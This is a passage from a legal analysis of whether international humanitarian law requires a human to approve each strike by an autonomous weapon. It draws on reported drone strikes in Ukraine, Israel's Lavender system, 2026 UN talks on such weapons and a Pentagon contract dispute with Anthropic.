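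Some states and experts argue that somebody must supervise an autonomous weapon and be able to stop it. According to Boulanin and colleagues, they rely on the general duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians, which they think requires users to keep assessing the attack while the weapon operates. Others reply that the law requires only the precautions that are feasible at the time. If the weapon has no data link, cancelling the attack is not feasible, and on this view the user had a duty to consider that before choosing the weapon.

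The reply is right that the text does not require every weapon to be recallable. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, and armies have gone on firing them under the Protocol. But a shell lands soon after firing, while a loitering munition may search for hours, so much more can change before it strikes. The words "becomes apparent" are also a problem, because nothing becomes apparent if nobody is watching, and an army could avoid the duty by choosing not to look.

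The ICRC says that an attacker may not use the features of an autonomous weapon as an excuse for omitting a precaution that another weapon would have made feasible. An army that could have used a supervised munition therefore cannot defend itself simply by saying that the one it launched was out of contact. The ICRC also says that instructions issued before an attack are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel the attack continues.

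The ICRC also says that autonomous weapons "need to be designed" so that users can monitor them and intervene. But its proposed treaty rules would require this only as far as feasible, with self-destruction or self-neutralisation as the fallback. This suggests that even the ICRC does not think a weapon is unlawful merely because nobody can stop it.

Article 57(2)(b) does not say who must cancel an attack, so its wording leaves room for a munition that aborts when it detects, say, a red cross on a roof. The ICRC accepts that such features can help but denies that they alone satisfy the duty to take precautions. Even on its strictest reading, the article requires only a human "on the loop" who can stop a strike, which is less than the human "in the loop" that the strong claim requires.

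### The reported strikes near Bakhmut

In June 2026, the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist about a test in which autonomous drones had killed Russian soldiers two years earlier. According to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), Ukrainian forces sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in autonomous mode, with no data link or video. "Everything it sees will be killed," Kokhanovskyy said. People later flew ordinary drones over the area and concluded that the victims included "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

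The evidence for the strikes is thin. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that Kyiv has not officially confirmed it. Ukraine's stated policy prohibits using AI in the final stage of an interception. There is no video from the drones, so the deaths are inferred from what the later flights found. These accounts do not give the target profile, the size of the area or the length of the search, and do not establish whether anyone had checked for civilians.

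If the report is accurate, the strikes broke the law under the strong claim, because no human approved the individual targets. Under the middle claim, their legality depends on the missing details. The strikes would be easiest to defend if the drones searched for only a few minutes over a small, closely watched patch of front line with no civilians. Even then, if the drones attacked everything they saw, as Kokhanovskyy described, their users had to be confident that no wounded or surrendering soldier would come into view and that no truck would be carrying casualties. It is hard to see how they could have been confident of that on an active front. Kokhanovskyy may have been exaggerating, however, and drones that use AI to search for targets presumably have some target profile.

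In a more recent case, a small Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall on 6 July and killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Ukrainian investigators who examined the wreckage say that Russia lets AI choose the final target. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, adds that the operators had programmed the drone to destroy propane tanks, and argues that they "selected a target category, not a victim". That is true, but the drone seems to have killed these people because it failed to clear a building, not because it mistook them for a target. The more important legal decision came before launch, when people chose to attack a petrol station. Fuel tanks at a petrol station are a military objective only in particular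 circumstances. If that choice of target was unlawful, a human watching the last seconds of the flight could not have made it lawful.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz is more convincing about proof. Once a drone has lost contact, investigators may be unable to establish what it detected, so the main evidence of whether people met their duties becomes the instructions they gave before launch. The middle claim would be difficult to enforce unless armies kept records of those judgements.

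### Approval without judgement

The reports about Lavender, the Israeli targeting system, raise the opposite problem, because people approved the strikes. In an investigation by Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 by the Israeli sister publications +972 and Local Call (Fortune, 2024), one source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp". They would normally give each target about "20 seconds" before authorising a bombing, the source said, to make sure the person was male (quoted in Longreads, 2024). This is one person's account and does not establish an average for the whole army.

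At that pace, one reviewer could approve 180 targets an hour. The Lieber Institute post cites a reported error rate of 10%. If that rate applied here, 18 of the 180 would be wrongly identified, and checking each target's sex would catch only the women among them. A human would have approved every strike, but it is very doubtful that the reviewer would have done everything feasible to verify the targets. That duty binds Israel under customary law, although Israel is not a party to the Protocol.

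The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute this account. They told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and that their directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) also quotes the reply as saying that the database is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The dispute is about what the analysts did. The IDF did not argue that human approval would have been enough without independent examination.

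## What states do, say and have agreed

If the text of Additional Protocol I does not settle how closely a human must be involved in targeting decisions, states may have settled it in another way. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires anyone interpreting a treaty to take account of later agreements between its parties about what it means, and of later practice that establishes such an agreement. States' practice and legal views could also have established a customary rule.

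### Weapons already in service

For more than a century, armed forces have used weapons that strike without a person approving each target. Mines are the oldest example, and the Phalanx in automatic mode is another. The Harpy, a loitering munition that Israel developed in the 1980s and later exported, circles until it detects the signal of an air-defence radar, then dives at the radar. Its operators choose the area and the kind of radar, but nobody approves the specific radar it hits.

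This practice is good evidence that the strong claim is not a rule of customary law. A customary rule needs general state practice that follows it, but by Horowitz's count around 40 militaries have deployed weapons that depart from this one. Other governments have not generally protested that a Phalanx breaks the law whenever it fires without an operator's approval. Singapore's delegate told the Geneva talks that air defences may have only seconds to respond, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully (United Nations, 2026, automatic transcript). Mines are a weaker precedent, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines. But those states objected mainly because the mines cannot tell a soldier from a child and stay live long after a war, and the ban does not cover anti-vehicle mines.

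The practice gives much less support to the weak claim, because armed forces have mostly used these weapons narrowly. A Phalanx fires at fast objects heading for its ship, usually at sea, and the crew can switch it off. A Harpy searches for and attacks air-defence radars, which civilians do not normally operate. Before activating either weapon, a person can judge nearly everything it might hit, as the middle claim requires. Buying one therefore does not mean that a government has accepted that a drone may search for and attack people in a town.

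The narrow uses don't prove the middle claim either. The ICRC told the Geneva talks that limits on targets, duration and area "reflect existing military practice", but navies may have non-legal reasons for them. A captain may limit a Phalanx's time on automatic just to avoid shooting down the ship's own helicopter. That habit would help create a customary rule only if navies followed it because they thought the law required it.

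### What governments say the law requires

Parties to the CCW discuss autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). In 2019, the group agreed by consensus that human judgement is "essential" to ensure that the use of these weapons complies with international law. This is hard to reconcile with Jensen's view that machines might one day perform the whole legal analysis. But the group did not specify what a human must judge, or when, and its report listed the type and degree of human involvement among the questions that needed more work.

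In the same year Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's general counsel, denied that the treaties seek human control as an end in itself. On this view, control matters only as far as it helps armies follow the rules. A joint statement by 70 states in 2022 put more emphasis on control, stressing that humans must exert appropriate control, judgement and involvement. But it also presented control as a way to ensure compliance with the law, and it did not specify how much control is "appropriate".

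The Pentagon uses the same word in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. Because the directive does not require manual control, an operator can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to launch a weapon. Many of the directive's safeguards apply even earlier, including the realistic testing, verification and legal review listed in the Lieber Institute post. The 2023 version also requires senior officials to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. This approval does not authorize any particular strike, and some supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases are exempt from it.

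The Lieber Institute post goes further, stating that commanders and operators must in practice be able to intervene in a weapon's functions and override them. The phrase "appropriate levels" does not have to mean that much, and a munition without a data link could not meet this requirement. In any case, a government may impose a standard on its own forces for reasons of safety or reputation, so the directive is evidence of customary law only to the extent that the US government believes the law requires that standard.

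At the GGE's March 2026 session, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. A Pentagon memo had apparently already dropped the directive's requirement, but according to the Lieber Institute, the delegation still defended its wording as reflecting Pentagon policy.

Pakistan's delegate later objected to similar US wording. According to the United Nations transcript, the delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act, and said a diligent commander could satisfy a duty of care "whatever the system was capable of doing". The distinction is sound, but it matters less in extreme cases. If nobody could direct a weapon or limit its effects, using it would be indiscriminate however careful the commander was.

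### The argument over one paragraph

The GGE held its last session from 31 August to 4 September 2026. States had spent years discussing drafts that referred to "context-appropriate human judgement and control". That week the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, proposed "control and human judgment" instead.

The change of order mattered to delegations. Israel's delegate argued that people could easily read "human judgment and control", as a single concept, to mean ongoing human control over the weapon. Pakistan wanted judgment first, because a person works out what the law requires and then uses control to put that judgment into effect. Belgium pointed out it had already compromised by giving up the phrase "meaningful human control".

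The chair's draft also provided that humans could exercise control "directly or indirectly", as long as they determined from the attack's anticipated effects that using the weapon would comply with IHL. Norway objected that this suggested a determination before activation would always be enough. It accepted that this was sometimes true, but argued that the duty of constant care could require a new assessment as circumstances changed. Pakistan feared that, under the draft, a state that made the determination in good faith would have no further duty to constrain the weapon.

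Ireland proposed that humans must also remain able to act on their judgement for as long as the weapon operates. Singapore thought this implied constant control, which would contradict the idea of autonomy. Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack, and that an autonomous weapon might be able to abort by itself even then. Norway replied that the proposal did not require constant control. It said that if the law required a new judgement at some point, a person had to be able to apply that judgement to the weapon then.

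Norway's reading is a demanding version of the middle claim. It would make a munition that nobody can recall hard to use in a changing environment, but it would not require approval of each engagement. Norway also wanted to limit how many engagements a weapon could carry out before someone had to reauthorise it, and Nigeria and the ICRC wanted the text to mention the number of engagements. Such a limit would be unnecessary under the strong claim, because every engagement would need its own approval.

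Sri Lanka came closest to claiming that the law requires a human to make every targeting decision. It called the word "indirectly" a legal loophole that would let machines carry out attacks "without active real-time human supervision". But a person can supervise an attack, watching and able to intervene, without approving each target. Sri Lanka's delegate also acknowledged the practical difficulties and welcomed attempts at compromise.

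Other delegations said explicitly that the law contains no separate duty of control. Australia's delegate called control and human judgement "not a distinct legal obligation" but a means of complying with IHL. Denmark's delegate said that IHL has no explicit rule on the matter, but that using an autonomous weapon always requires some form of human involvement. Israel objected even to the determination in the chair's draft, because someone might read it as requiring a human decision about each specific use. The ICRC, which favours strict new rules, agreed that IHL does not always require people to control the weapon directly, but it holds that they must control the weapon's effects in a specific attack.

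### What the GGE agreed

The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch presented it to a preparatory meeting the following week. According to the United Nations transcript, he said the report included a requirement of control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the international law applicable in armed conflict, and specified how people exercise them. Italy's delegate added that people may exercise them directly or indirectly.

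Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomes the affirmation of human control and judgement but calls the report "significantly watered down". It blames states including Russia and the United States for insisting on changes. The final version no longer refers to ethical considerations, to the design and development of weapons, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Losing predictability matters for the middle claim, which depends on it, but the loss is only partial. In den Bosch said that the agreed measures to reduce risk still depend on people being able to understand the weapon's use and anticipated effects.

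The report's description of an autonomous weapon may count against the strong claim more than its language on control does. EJIL: Talk! quotes paragraph 25, which covers a system capable of identifying, selecting and fatally engaging a target "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to the United Nations transcript, before the adoption the chair recorded the group's understanding of part of this paragraph, which distinguishes a group of targets that personnel have picked out, such as a particular enemy formation, from a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. A weapon that chooses within a class falls under the description.

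States did not treat all weapons that choose their own targets as unlawful. France's delegate described the outcome as prohibiting some systems and regulating others. Regulating these weapons would make little sense if every strike they made without human approval were already illegal. A non-binding report cannot legalise what a treaty forbids, but the treaty rules on attacks do not clearly forbid such strikes.

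The report is also a weak basis for any new duty. The day before it was adopted, according to another transcript from the United Nations (2026), France reminded delegations that the text was not a treaty, and Portugal said they were "not codifying or developing new international law". The 128 parties to the CCW are not the same group of states as the parties to Additional Protocol I, so their consensus is not straightforwardly an agreement about what the Protocol means.

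Türkiye went further and formally recorded its understanding that references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct human control at every phase. It also said that by accepting the text it was not acknowledging any settled rule of customary law. Denying that constant control is required would not by itself contradict the strong claim, since a person could approve each strike without steering the weapon between strikes. But Türkiye also insisted that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within limits that a human authorised beforehand, which is much closer to the middle or weak claim.

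Russia agrees that human control is important for compliance with IHL but wants states to decide what form it takes. In practice this is the weak claim, because if each state may choose, the only common standard by which other states can call its choice unlawful is the ordinary rules on attacks.

### Whether seeking a treaty concedes a gap

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to begin drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reproduces two contrasting accounts of the outcome. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward, while Swissinfo emphasised that states had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban, which nearly 100 countries supported and the United States, among others, opposed.

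Support for negotiations had grown quickly. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil, speaking for 42 countries, called the draft a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating.

The number of governments seeking a treaty does not settle whether existing law already requires a human to approve each engagement, although opponents of such a requirement may cite it as an admission that the law does not. States often write down duties they already have. In the Genocide Convention of 1948, the parties "confirm" that genocide is a crime under international law. The CCW's protocol on mines repeats the ban on indiscriminate use and adds technical requirements, such as making anti-personnel mines detectable. A state can therefore want a treaty on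 autonomous weapons because existing law does not address the question, because it is vague, or because other states are ignoring it.

The reasons that governments give are better evidence than the number of governments. Austria wants legal clarity to prevent many differing national interpretations, and Panama spoke of developing IHL "to clarify the existing norms". Neither reason implies a gap in existing law. But Belgium wanted to avoid "merely restating IHL", and Sri Lanka said that specific, binding rules must complement current law. Sri Lanka's view is especially significant because Sri Lanka came nearest of any state to the strong claim and still did not think existing law was enough.

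States that resist a treaty also have an interest in how people read the law. Russia and Israel both maintain that existing IHL is sufficient, which helps them argue against new restrictions. But neither infers that IHL requires human approval, and Israel expressly rejects a required human determination for each use. So states on both sides of the treaty debate mostly agree that the present rules do not require a person to approve every strike.

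The UN General Assembly has not settled the matter either. Its resolution of 1 December 2025, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, affirmed that IHL and human rights law apply to these weapons, but that leaves open what IHL requires of the people who use them.

### "Any lawful use"

In 2026, the difference between what the law forbids and what a new rule might forbid became a commercial problem. According to the Lieber Institute post, the Pentagon resisted contract limits on using Anthropic's models for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and insisted on access for "any lawful use".

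If the strong claim were true, the restriction on weapons would have added little, because a licence for "any lawful use" would already exclude an engagement that no human had approved. If the claim is false, the two terms permit different things. Suppose the Navy wanted to put a company's model into a munition that searches the open sea for one class of enemy warship. "Any lawful use" would allow the Navy to launch the munition once a commander had properly judged every strike it might make, but a ban on fully autonomous weapons would rule out the launch even then.

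Even under the middle claim, the terms would partly overlap. Both would rule out releasing a drone over a crowded town when the army couldn't predict what it would attack. But they would differ in who applies the test. The Pentagon's own lawyers would normally decide whether a use was lawful, and they would need operational details that a supplier might never see. A company could more easily find out whether a weapon waits for a human to approve each target.

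The Pentagon's refusal does not prove that it planned to use Anthropic's models in such weapons. A buyer may reject even a redundant restriction because it does not want a supplier to police its operations. But the wording would matter if the Pentagon relaxed its directive, because a contractual ban would still apply, whereas a licence for any lawful use would permit whatever the law allowed.
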